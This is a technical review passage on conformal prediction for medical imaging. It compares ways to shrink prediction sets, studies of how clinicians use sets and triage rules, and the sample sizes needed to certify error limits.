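Test-time augmentation makes several altered copies of each new image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and combines the network's outputs for them. In *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) apply it before conformal calibration. They use 20% of the held-out labelled images to learn a weight for each kind of alteration and the other 80% to calibrate. The weights are fixed before calibration, and calibration images and new images go through the same procedure, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

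All the tests used natural images: ImageNet, iNaturalist (10,000 species) and CUB-Birds (200 kinds of bird). With a 50-layer network, RAPS and 12 kinds of alteration, the mean set sizes before and after were:

| Collection | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.55 → 2.31 | 5.64 → 4.89 | 37.8 → 31.2 |
| iNaturalist | 2.91 → 2.63 | 7.99 → 6.68 | 61.4 → 53.2 |
| CUB-Birds | 2.04 → 1.89 | 3.62 → 3.57 | 15.3 → 14.0 |

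MIT's news article *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* opens with chest X-rays and reports that the method shrinks sets by up to 30%, but the study included no medical images. The paper's abstract gives average reductions of 10% to 14%, and the largest reduction in its two main tables is 23.5%, for a 101-layer network at a 99% coverage target. The 30% figure also appears in the paper's conclusion and may come from its tests with APS, where the reductions were larger.

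Using a more accurate network reduced set size about as much as augmentation did. At the 90% target on ImageNet, a 101-layer network without augmentation gave sets of 2.27 classes, compared with 2.31 for a 50-layer network with augmentation, although the larger network was only 1.3 percentage points more accurate than the 50-layer one. Shanmugam and colleagues write that the augmented 50-layer network beats the plain 101-layer one, but in their RAPS results this is true only at the 99% target. A 152-layer network, 2.2 points more accurate than the 50-layer one, gave sets of 2.11 classes. Augmentation reduced these to 1.99, so the two improvements can be combined.

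Sets shrank most for the hard classes, whose sets had been largest. At the 95% and 99% targets, coverage was about as even across set sizes as before.

Medical classifiers may gain less from augmentation. It helped mainly by moving the true class up the list of unlikely classes, for example from 200th place to 100th, and only 3% of the sets that shrank had a corrected top answer. A classifier with eight diagnoses has no such long list. Augmentation also has to leave the correct class unchanged. Flipping an image of a left kidney makes it look like a right kidney, which is a different class in OrganAMNIST.

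Learning the weights requires labelled images. Shanmugam and colleagues found no consistent gain on the bird dataset, possibly because they had only 2,827 labelled images for both learning the weights and calibration. Simply averaging the outputs for a crop and a flip needs no labels, and it reduced the average ImageNet set from 2.55 to 2.33 classes at the 90% target. Each altered copy requires one more pass through the network.

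### Training with a penalty on set size

Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the correct class a high probability, regardless of how large the sets are after calibration. Colombo and Vovk (2020), in *Training conformal predictors*, instead trained directly on a measure of conformal performance, the sum of the p-values of the wrong labels. In a small test on two kinds of handwritten digit, using a model with one adjustable parameter, this worked better than training on prediction error.

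The best-known version for neural networks is ConfTr, which Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, it builds on earlier work by Bellotti and adds the calibration step to the training. *C-Adapter* (2024) describes how it works. For each small batch of training images, the software simulates calibration to get a threshold q, builds the prediction sets and adds their size to the training penalty:

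total penalty = classification penalty + lambda · max(0, size − 1)

Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so it needs a penalty that changes smoothly, while a class is either in a set or not. ConfTr therefore counts each class as a fraction between 0 and 1:

size = Σ 1 / (1 + exp((s(x, y) − q)/T)), summed over all classes y.

A class counts as almost 1 if its score is far below the threshold and almost 0 if its score is far above it. T controls how sharply the count changes.

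The coverage guarantee comes from ordinary split conformal prediction rather than from the simulated calibration. The developers apply split conformal prediction after training, with a hard threshold and fresh calibration images.

Later methods address weaknesses in this scheme. A threshold from one small batch is noisy, so *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (2025) learns the threshold alongside the network. ConfTr also gives every class the same penalty weight. In *Class Adaptive Conformal Training*, Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) give each class its own weight, which rises during training while that class's sets remain too large. They compared these methods on natural images with LAC and a 90% target. In the "unbalanced" rows, some classes had far fewer training images than others:

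| Collection | Ordinary training | ConfTr | Learned threshold | Weight per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3.41 | 4.76 | 2.81 | 2.56 |
| ImageNet | 5.87 | 5.45 | 5.00 | 4.99 |
| CIFAR-100, unbalanced | 8.30 | 7.84 | 4.21 | 3.03 |
| ImageNet, unbalanced | 9.25 | 6.60 | 5.78 | 4.99 |

ConfTr produced larger sets than ordinary training on the balanced CIFAR-100. The newest method made sets smaller in every comparison, most of all with unbalanced training data, without worsening coverage for rare classes. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, the average gap between a class's coverage and the target fell from 6.9 to 4.5 percentage points.

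The networks in this comparison were weak, however. In *Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity*, Fargion, Dabah and Tirer (2026) trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training and reached 80.9% accuracy. Its LAC sets averaged 1.62 classes at the same 90% target, compared with 2.56 for the best size-penalised network. On ImageNet, Dabah and Tirer's 152-layer network gave LAC sets of 1.95 classes, compared with 4.99. Marani and colleagues report sets of 2.96 digits for ordinary training on handwritten digits, which simple networks classify correctly about 98% of the time. A penalty on set size might still help a strong network, but these results do not show that it does.

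It is also unclear whether they used separate images to adjust the class weights and to set the final threshold. They adjust the weights on a validation set, but in one sentence they call it the calibration set. If they also set the threshold on those images, the coverage guarantee would no longer hold.

Jia, Shi and colleagues, in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds*, criticise ConfTr's smoothed size because it stayed far from the true set size throughout training on CIFAR-100. Their method multiplies the ordinary classification penalty for each image by the rank of the true class, so the penalty is five times larger when the true class ranks fifth. They report sets 21% smaller on average than those of other size-penalised methods.

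The theoretical support for these methods is weak for medical tasks. The proven upper limit on the average set size is the average rank of the true class plus K · (1 − alpha + 1/(n + 1)), where K is the number of classes, n is the number of calibration examples and alpha is the allowed error rate. With eight diagnoses and a 90% coverage target, this limit is more than 8.2 classes, although a set can contain at most eight.

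All these methods require access to the training process, so they are of no use to a hospital that has bought a finished classifier.

### Fixing the size and letting the error rate vary

Doctors may have time to consider only three or four diagnoses. If a doctor sees a set of five and lowers the coverage target until three remain, the ordinary guarantee no longer applies, because the error rate depends on the image. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that e-values allow the error rate to be chosen this way. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, use e-values to limit the size of every set.

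An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1. For a candidate label y, it compares the label's score with the average score:

E(y) = s(x, y) / [(S_1 + … + S_n + s(x, y)) / (n + 1)]

For the true label, E is n + 1 times the new image's share of the total score. Exchangeability makes every image's expected share 1/(n + 1), so the expected value of E is 1. A non-negative quantity with an expected value of 1 has a probability of at most alpha of reaching 1/alpha or more. The set of labels with E(y) < 1/alpha therefore has at least 1 − alpha coverage.

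To limit the size, the method chooses the smallest error rate at which the set has no more than the allowed number of labels. Take the squamous cell carcinoma from the first section, with softmax values of 44%, 43% and 13% for the top three diagnoses. Suppose that the fourth has 0.5%, that the score is −log p, and that 99 calibration images have an average score of 0.5. The results are:

| Largest set allowed | Prediction set | Error rate for this image |
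|---|---|---|
| 1 | basal cell carcinoma | 60% |
| 2 | basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma | 25% |
| 3 | the same two and actinic keratosis | 10% |

With this score, the sets are the network's top one, two or three classes. The method also gives an error rate for each image, so the doctor can see when a small set is unreliable.

The guarantee for these varying error rates holds only on average. Dividing the actual share of misses at each reported error rate by that rate gives a ratio, which is guaranteed to average at most 1 over all images. Sets with a reported rate of 10% could therefore miss more than 10% of the time if others miss less than their reported rate. When the rates vary little, coverage is at least about 1 minus the average rate.

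Gauthier and colleagues tested this on 62 kinds of handwritten characters, with 2,000 calibration images and sets limited to three or five labels. Average coverage was at least as high as the approximation predicts. However, each of the 100 runs used a single test image, so the measured coverage could easily be off by several percentage points.

*Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the limit on set size vary by image and estimates the average coverage from the calibration data. As *Beyond Procedure* describes, the method treats each calibration image as if it were new, finds its error rate and averages the results. Before seeing any patients, a hospital could use this to estimate how much coverage it would lose by limiting sets to three diagnoses.

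### Scores that favour related diagnoses or single answers

To keep related diagnoses together, Fargion and colleagues add a penalty to any score for classes outside the group of the network's top answer:

s_new = s + lambda · d

d is 0 for a class in the same group as the top answer and 1 for any other class. In a second version, d depends on how similar the network's internal representations of the two classes are, so no one has to define groups. The researchers choose lambda on half of the calibration images and compute the threshold on the other half, which preserves the coverage guarantee.

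The penalty provably never adds a class from another group, although it can add classes from the same group. In tests on natural images, the sets also became smaller. With the second version on CIFAR-100, LAC sets shrank from 3.68 to 2.92 classes at a 95% coverage target and from 1.62 to 1.53 at 90%. RAPS sets shrank from 3.83 to 3.17 and from 2.70 to 1.89 at the same targets.

The largest gap between any class's coverage and the target changed little in most tests, but it grew in some. With RAPS on ImageNet at a 95% target, the gap rose from 21 to 30 percentage points.

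The choice of groups could leave a cancer out of the set. Suppose the groups are harmless and malignant, and a classifier gives a photograph softmax values of 0.55 for mole, 0.25 for melanoma and 0.18 for seborrhoeic keratosis. With a LAC threshold of 0.80, the set is "mole or melanoma". A penalty of 0.1 on labels outside the top label's group raises melanoma's score from 0.75 to 0.85 and might raise the threshold to 0.83. The set then becomes "mole or seborrhoeic keratosis", which is no smaller and omits the possible cancer, although overall coverage still meets the target. Grouping melanoma with the moles it resembles would avoid this, but the sets would then mix harmless and malignant diagnoses.

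In *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025) propose a score that minimises the chance of a set containing more or fewer than one class. On image classification and multiple-choice questions for language models, it increased the frequency of single-class sets, sometimes by more than 20%, with little effect on average set size.

Mehrtens and colleagues point out that coverage does not control how many singletons are wrong. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get singletons, 40 of them wrong, and 60 other sets also miss the true label. With a score that favours singletons, 600 patients might get them, with 70 wrong and 30 other misses. Coverage is 90% in both cases, but the share of singletons that are wrong rises from 8% to almost 12%.

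Ghosh and colleagues replace some sets with a single label, using the photographs of mouth lesions described earlier. Their rule applies when the network's top answer is the middle category (lesions that may become cancer) and the set contains another label. It then chooses the most probable of the other labels. The share of lesions that got the right label rose from 64% to 82% among the 84 test cancers and from 57% to 70% among harmless lesions, but 17 of the 368 lesions in the middle category lost their correct label. The study does not report the average set size before and after.

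The coverage guarantee applies to the standard prediction set, not to these final labels, because the rule chooses them from a modified set with no formal guarantee. The standard set, with an 80% target, contained "cancer" for 64 of the 84 cancers. The final label was "cancer" for 69 of them, so at least five correct labels were not in the standard set.

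## What clinicians and decision rules do with a set

Smaller sets are worth having only if doctors make better decisions with them. A few studies have measured this by giving people sets, lists or uncertainty maps. Other researchers focus less on the set and calibrate the action that follows, such as a biopsy or a routine check-up.

### Ruling a disease out and ruling it in

Lu and colleagues interviewed clinicians and identified two uses for prediction sets, ruling out critical conditions and ruling them in. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A doctor can rule out a critical condition before giving a drug that would be dangerous to a patient who has it, or rule one in to decide which patients should stay in hospital.

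Wide sets cause far more trouble when clinicians act on a condition's inclusion than when they act on its omission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 patients have the condition, and that a separate threshold puts it in the sets of 18 of them and of 30% of the others. Of the 688 patients whose sets omit the condition, only two have it, so the omission is reassuring. Of the 312 whose sets include it, only 18 (6%) have it, and keeping them all in hospital would use beds for 294 patients without the condition.

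People who label everyday images use sets in similar ways. According to Hullman and colleagues, some participants in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) chose a label first and then checked whether the set contained it. Others read the set first and considered only its labels. Some people may also consider similar labels that the set omits.

According to Jessica Hullman's blog post on medical uses of conformal prediction, some papers describe the nonconformity score as if it detected unusual patients. A doctor who believed that might trust a small set for an image from an unfamiliar scanner, even though small sets can have very low coverage on such images.

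### Studies with doctors and other readers

Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, gave 62 cardiologists either a single suggested diagnosis or a set. Diagnostic accuracy was significantly higher with sets. On complex cases, the group averages differed by 0.53 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average cardiologist with sets would do better than about 70% of those with single answers. For cardiologists with less than ten years of experience, d was 0.67.

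These results come from electrocardiograms, not medical images. The researchers also simulated the AI advice, so the study measures the effect of the advice's format but does not show how doctors would respond to a real classifier's sets and mistakes.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from a list of diagnoses. In the study, 101 American radiologists were each asked to diagnose 20 CT and MRI cases. One group worked alone, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4, an older language model. Of these three, one group saw a single diagnosis, one saw five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

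| Advice | Change in accuracy against no advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | +5.0 points | −1.8 to +11.8 |
| List of five | +2.5 points | −4.0 to +9.0 |
| Step-by-step argument | +12.2 points | +5.3 to +19.2 |

Radiologists with the list also followed wrong advice more often. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, they gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for radiologists who saw a single diagnosis. The comparison rests on few cases, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in about seven of the 20 cases with the list and five with the single answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options makes doctors less likely to think of a diagnosis not on it. If so, the one in ten conformal sets that omit the true diagnosis at a 90% target could mislead doctors in the same way.

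However, GPT-4's lists were not conformal sets. Every list had five entries, however clear the case, and included the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, with no coverage guarantee. A conformal set can be shorter for a clear image, and this seems to help. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 450 paid participants, compared conformal sets with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. People were more accurate with conformal sets on all three tasks, with a Cohen's d of 0.4 to 0.7. The tasks were not medical, though, and reading a set took time. People with no list were fastest on one task, sorting texts by emotion.

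In another experiment, reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), researchers calibrated a classifier on 120 photographs from 16 everyday categories, built every set that any conformal score could produce from it, and turned the sets into multiple-choice questions. Participants were more accurate with smaller sets unless the image was very easy.

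The smallest set at a given coverage is not necessarily the most helpful one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) used a search algorithm to build sets to maximise a simulated person's accuracy. The simulated person was more accurate with these sets than with conformal ones, though real people may choose differently.

Doctors can miss errors more easily when they trust a model's confident output. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues showed radiation oncologists maps of where a network was unsure about the outlines it had drawn for prostate cancer treatment. The doctors worked faster and edited the regions of low uncertainty less often. If doctors treat single-label sets the same way, they will probably check a wrong one less carefully than a set of three labels.

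### The same set, three different decisions

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set does not determine how a doctor should act, because it does not show which of its diagnoses is more likely. Their example has three possible states, which can stand for diseases A, B and C that affect one half, one third and one sixth of patients. A patient's set at a 95% target is {B, C}. One doctor might keep the usual ratio of B to C and estimate 63% for B, 32% for C and 5% for A. Another might treat the listed diseases as equally likely, at 50% each. A third, who knew the true diagnoses of many earlier patients with this exact set, could use the frequencies of those diagnoses, which might differ from both other estimates.

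A calibrated probability avoids this problem when the doctor has no further information, because the doctor can combine it with the cost of each mistake. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, by Li and Yu (2026), two dermatologists assigned such costs to four actions. The table shows these costs for a photograph whose set is "melanoma or mole", along with each action's expected cost if the lesion has a 5% chance of being melanoma and a 95% chance of being a mole.

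| Action | Cost if melanoma | Cost if mole | Worst case | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine follow-up | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Referral to a dermatologist | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.15 |
| Biopsy | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.90 |
| Urgent specialist pathway | 0 | 6 | 6 | 5.70 |

If the doctor also knows the probability of melanoma, routine follow-up has the lowest expected cost in this case. With these costs, it remains the best choice until that probability reaches one in seven, and biopsy becomes best at 40%. The doctor cannot tell a 5% chance of melanoma from a 50% chance using the set alone.

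However, a set does determine the action for a cautious doctor. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues about a decision-maker who knows only the set and wants the best guaranteed result across all populations in which the coverage holds. For error rates up to one half, the best strategy is to take the action whose worst outcome across the listed diagnoses is least bad, which in the example is the biopsy. The argument suits decisions where a missed diagnosis would be disastrous, but it also means a biopsy for every patient with this set, including those whose chance of melanoma is 5%.

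Sets also have two practical advantages over calibrated probabilities. The number of examples needed to calibrate the probabilities of many classes at once grows exponentially with the number of classes, whereas a coverage guarantee needs only a few hundred examples. A probability calibrated on images alone can also be wrong for a patient whose history the doctor knows, and a doctor who relies on it may make worse decisions than without it.

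### Calibrating the error of an action

If the action matters more than the list, a hospital can calibrate the action directly. Conformal risk control extends the coverage guarantee from "the set contains the truth" to other kinds of loss. Suppose a clinic sends a lesion to routine follow-up only if the network's probability of a severe disease is below a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off can only reduce the number of severe cases that go to routine follow-up. The clinic takes n calibration cases with a severe disease, counts the K that would wrongly go to routine follow-up, and chooses the highest cut-off for which

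(K + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ delta,

where delta is the error rate it accepts among severe cases. The added 1 stands for the new patient, as in the rank argument. For losses other than a simple yes or no, such as the share of a tumour that an outline misses, the sum of the losses replaces K and the largest possible loss replaces the 1.

With 42 severe cases and a limit of 5%, this rule allows one error, since (1 + 1)/(42 + 1) is 4.7%. But the guarantee is an average over many calibration sets, so a clinic that wants confidence in its own cut-off needs a stricter test.

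### Answering only when the error rate is low enough

Selective classification, which Mehrtens and colleagues recommend when a hospital mainly wants accurate single answers, applies such a test to the network's confidence cut-off. Calibration sets the cut-off in these steps:

1. Start with a high cut-off that still leaves a reasonable number of calibration images above it.
2. Count the wrong answers above the cut-off and compute an upper confidence limit for the error rate.
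3. Lower the cut-off step by step as long as this limit stays below the accepted error rate.
4. Use the last cut-off that passed, and send images below it to a doctor.

If 4 of 100 answers are wrong, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 8.9%, so the cut-off passes a test that requires the limit to be below 10%. If 2 of 50 are wrong, the observed rate is still 4%, but the upper limit is 12.1%, so the cut-off fails.

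*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, by Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, uses two cut-offs to sort head CT scans by the risk of a serious abnormality such as a haemorrhage or a tumour. Scans above the upper cut-off are high-risk, scans below the lower one are low-risk, and the rest are uncertain. The method aims to guarantee a positive predictive value, the share of high-risk scans that are abnormal, and a negative predictive value, the share of low-risk scans that are normal. The paper's formal definition describes false positive and false negative rates, but its results concern predictive values.

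The researchers calibrated an existing network on 3,000 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. With targets of 90% for high-risk scans and 95% for low-risk scans, they report that false positives fell from 233 to 8, or from 45% to 5%, while 14% of scans were uncertain. The study's results table lists about 5% of scans as uncertain for the same targets, so the 14% may come from a different setting.

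The network probably also flagged fewer abnormal scans as high-risk, which the headline figures don't show. If the percentages are shares of the scans flagged as high-risk, the network flagged about 520 scans before and 160 afterwards. The number of abnormal scans among them would then have dropped from about 285 to 150, and the other 135 or so would have moved to the uncertain or low-risk group.

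The guarantee for low-risk scans failed on a second collection of 827 scans, which a neuroradiologist with over 30 years of experience had labelled carefully. Only 87% to 94% of the scans in the low-risk group were normal, against a target of 95%, depending on how the researchers combined the results for the slices of a scan. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the calibration labels, which came from radiology reports and missed some abnormalities, so the low-risk group looked safer during calibration than it was.

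Triage alone gives doctors no list of possible diagnoses for the uncertain patients. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026) describes StratCP, a method that provides one. It first selects patients for immediate action while limiting the expected share of wrong predictions among them, for example to 5%. The remaining patients are harder to classify than average, so a threshold based on all calibration cases would produce sets that miss the true diagnosis too often. StratCP therefore calibrates their sets only on cases that the same rule would have deferred, which restores the coverage target within this group.

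On retinal images with 39 possible conditions, StratCP selected 119 patients on average with 4.8% errors, compared with 98 patients and 4.0% errors for standard conformal prediction. When predicting a gene mutation (IDH) from brain tumour slides, the standard method got 9.6% of its selected predictions wrong, almost twice the 5% limit, compared with 4.6% for StratCP.

### A penalty for harmful actions

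Li and Yu's own method, harm-constrained risk-optimal conformal prediction, chooses the set and the action together. Clinicians first name the severe diagnoses and the action that would be harmful for them. A severe-action error is a patient with a severe diagnosis who gets the harmful action, and its rate counts only severe cases. Li and Yu tested three tasks:

- On chest radiographs with four labels (normal, viral pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity), taking no action is harmful for the three abnormal ones.
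- On skin lesions with eight diagnoses, routine follow-up is harmful for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma.
- On retinal photographs with five grades of diabetic retinopathy, a routine rescreen is harmful for the two highest grades.

For each image, the software goes through every possible set S and picks the one that minimises

rho(S) − beta · p(S) + gamma · p_severe · h(S).

Here rho(S) is the worst-case loss of the best action for that set, allowing a 5% chance that the true diagnosis is not in the set. The second term favors sets with a high total softmax value p(S). The third is the new penalty, where h(S) is 1 if the chosen action is the harmful one and 0 otherwise, and p_severe is the network's total probability for the severe diagnoses. With gamma at zero, the method reduces to an earlier one without the penalty.

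Li and Yu divided the calibration images into three parts. They used the first to build a list of candidate pairs of beta and gamma, the second to test the coverage of each candidate, and the third to test its severe-action errors. The target coverage was 95%. The results are averages over ten random divisions, and the cost is in the units of the clinicians' cost tables:

| Images | Rule | Severe-action errors | Average cost | Mean set size |
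|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | Without penalty | 4.68% | 0.39 | 1.02 of 4 |
| | With penalty | 0.54% | 1.18 | 1.73 of 4 |
| | Never the harmful action | 0% | 2.94 | – |
| Skin lesions | Without penalty | 1.84% | 1.48 | 5.74 of 8 |
| | With penalty | 0.66% | 1.53 | 6.17 of 8 |
| | Never the harmful action | 0% | 1.25 | – |
| Retinal photographs | Without penalty | 0% | 1.51 | 3.99 of 5 |
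| | With penalty | 0% | 1.71 | 4.35 of 5 |
| | Never the harmful action | 0% | 1.42 | – |

On the chest radiographs, the new method cut severe-action errors from about one in 21 abnormal cases to one in 185, but tripled the average cost. The penalty does not explain all of this reduction, since the new method's sets also had 99% coverage, compared with 95% for the earlier method, and the two used the calibration images differently. Conformal risk control did about as well, with an error rate of 0.30% and a cost of 1.36.

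On the other two tasks, a rule that never takes the harmful action made no severe-action errors and cost less than the new method. The skin lesion costs may explain why. If a set includes both mole and melanoma, the cautious action is a biopsy, with a worst-case cost of 3. Adding the other six diagnoses leaves that cost at 3 and increases the reward for p(S), so the method tends to add them. Li and Yu note that their objective has no penalty on set size. The wide sets then lead to biopsies of moles at a cost of 3 each, when a referral would have cost 1.

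The results also depend on costs that nobody has checked against patients' or clinics' experience. When Li and Yu halved the cost of harmful actions on the chest radiographs, no candidate met the 1% error limit even on the calibration data, and errors rose to 3.05%. When they added the option of referring a patient to a doctor, the average cost on one split of the data fell from 1.08 to between 0.28 and 0.40, but the software referred 22% to 100% of patients, depending on the cost assigned to a referral.

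### Why 42 cases without an error are too few

Li and Yu certify a policy only if a statistical test shows that its severe-action error rate is within the limit. If the test fails, they report the policy's observed performance without a guarantee. They also refuse claims about a single disease that lack enough cases. The number of cases needed follows from the best possible result, no errors at all:

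1. Suppose the true error rate is exactly delta. The chance of seeing no error in n severe cases is (1 − delta)^n.
2. To rule out a rate this high, that chance has to be no more than eta, the accepted probability of a false certificate.
3. Solving (1 − delta)^n ≤ eta gives n ≥ log(eta) / log(1 − delta), rounded up.

A single test with an error limit of 5% and an eta of 0.05 needs at least 59 cases, even if there are no errors. The skin-lesion data had 42 squamous cell carcinomas for this test, with no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, 42 cases would have no errors 12% of the time. This is more than the 5% that eta allows, so 42 cases are too few to certify the claim.

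Testing many candidates makes the requirement stricter, because one of them could pass by luck. Li and Yu divide 0.05 among all the tests. With 336 candidates and four tests for each, the threshold for each test, eta, is about 0.000037, and the number of error-free cases required, n, rises to 199. By the same calculation, 42 error-free cases rule out only error rates above 21.6%.

| Severe cases | Available | Needed for a 5% limit | Needed for a 1% limit |
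|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs, all severe | 366 | 242 | 1,233 |
| Skin lesions, all severe | 344 | 199 | 1,015 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma alone | 42 | 199 | 1,015 |
| Retinal photographs, all severe | 65 | 180 | 918 |

At a 5% limit, Li and Yu could certify the chest and skin policies overall and the claim for melanoma alone, which had 302 cases. They could certify nothing at 1%. Testing fewer candidates helps only partly, because even with a single candidate, the chest radiographs would still need 459 severe cases for a 1% limit.

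Squamous cell carcinomas made up about 2.5% of the calibration images, and only a third of those images went into the error test. Getting 199 squamous cell carcinomas into the test by labelling more lesions at random would take about 24,000 calibration images, up from 5,066. Because the error rate concerns only severe cases, a hospital could instead collect more images of squamous cell carcinomas, as long as they resemble those of its future patients.

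### Regulators, guidelines and prospective trials

Regulators' general requirements are relevant to how a hospital uses a model's uncertainty, but they do not prescribe prediction sets. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must state each system's accuracy in its instructions and design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. In their 2021 principles for machine learning in medical devices, American, Canadian and British regulators ask developers to assess the human and the AI as a team. For a prediction set, that would mean measuring doctors' decisions as well as the set's coverage and size.

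Recalibration also raises a regulatory question because it changes how an approved device behaves. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers describe certain future changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan. A new threshold from local scans could be such a change. Angelopoulos and colleagues, who cite the agency's guidance on these plans, suggest that regulators could also use conformal triage to check a manufacturer's validation. Any stated guarantee should come with the number of calibration cases it is based on.

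Clinical guidelines mostly concern actions, such as when to refer a patient, so they are easier to combine with a triage rule than with a list of diagnoses. Li and Yu used a British guideline on suspected cancer and an American one on diabetic retinopathy to rank their actions. They had to borrow the 1% error limit from emergency medicine, where it reflects how much risk doctors accept when they send patients with chest pain home. The five clinicians in the study endorsed it as a reference point.

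None of these studies was a prospective trial in which doctors used conformal sets or triage groups to treat patients. The cardiologists and radiologists worked on prepared cases, and the head CT and harm-constrained studies used past images. Li and Yu propose starting with a silent trial, in which the software runs on new patients but nobody acts on its output. The hospital would compare the recommended actions with the eventual diagnoses and estimate how many referrals to expect. A supervised study would then measure how often doctors override the software, how long urgent cases wait, and what happens to the patients.
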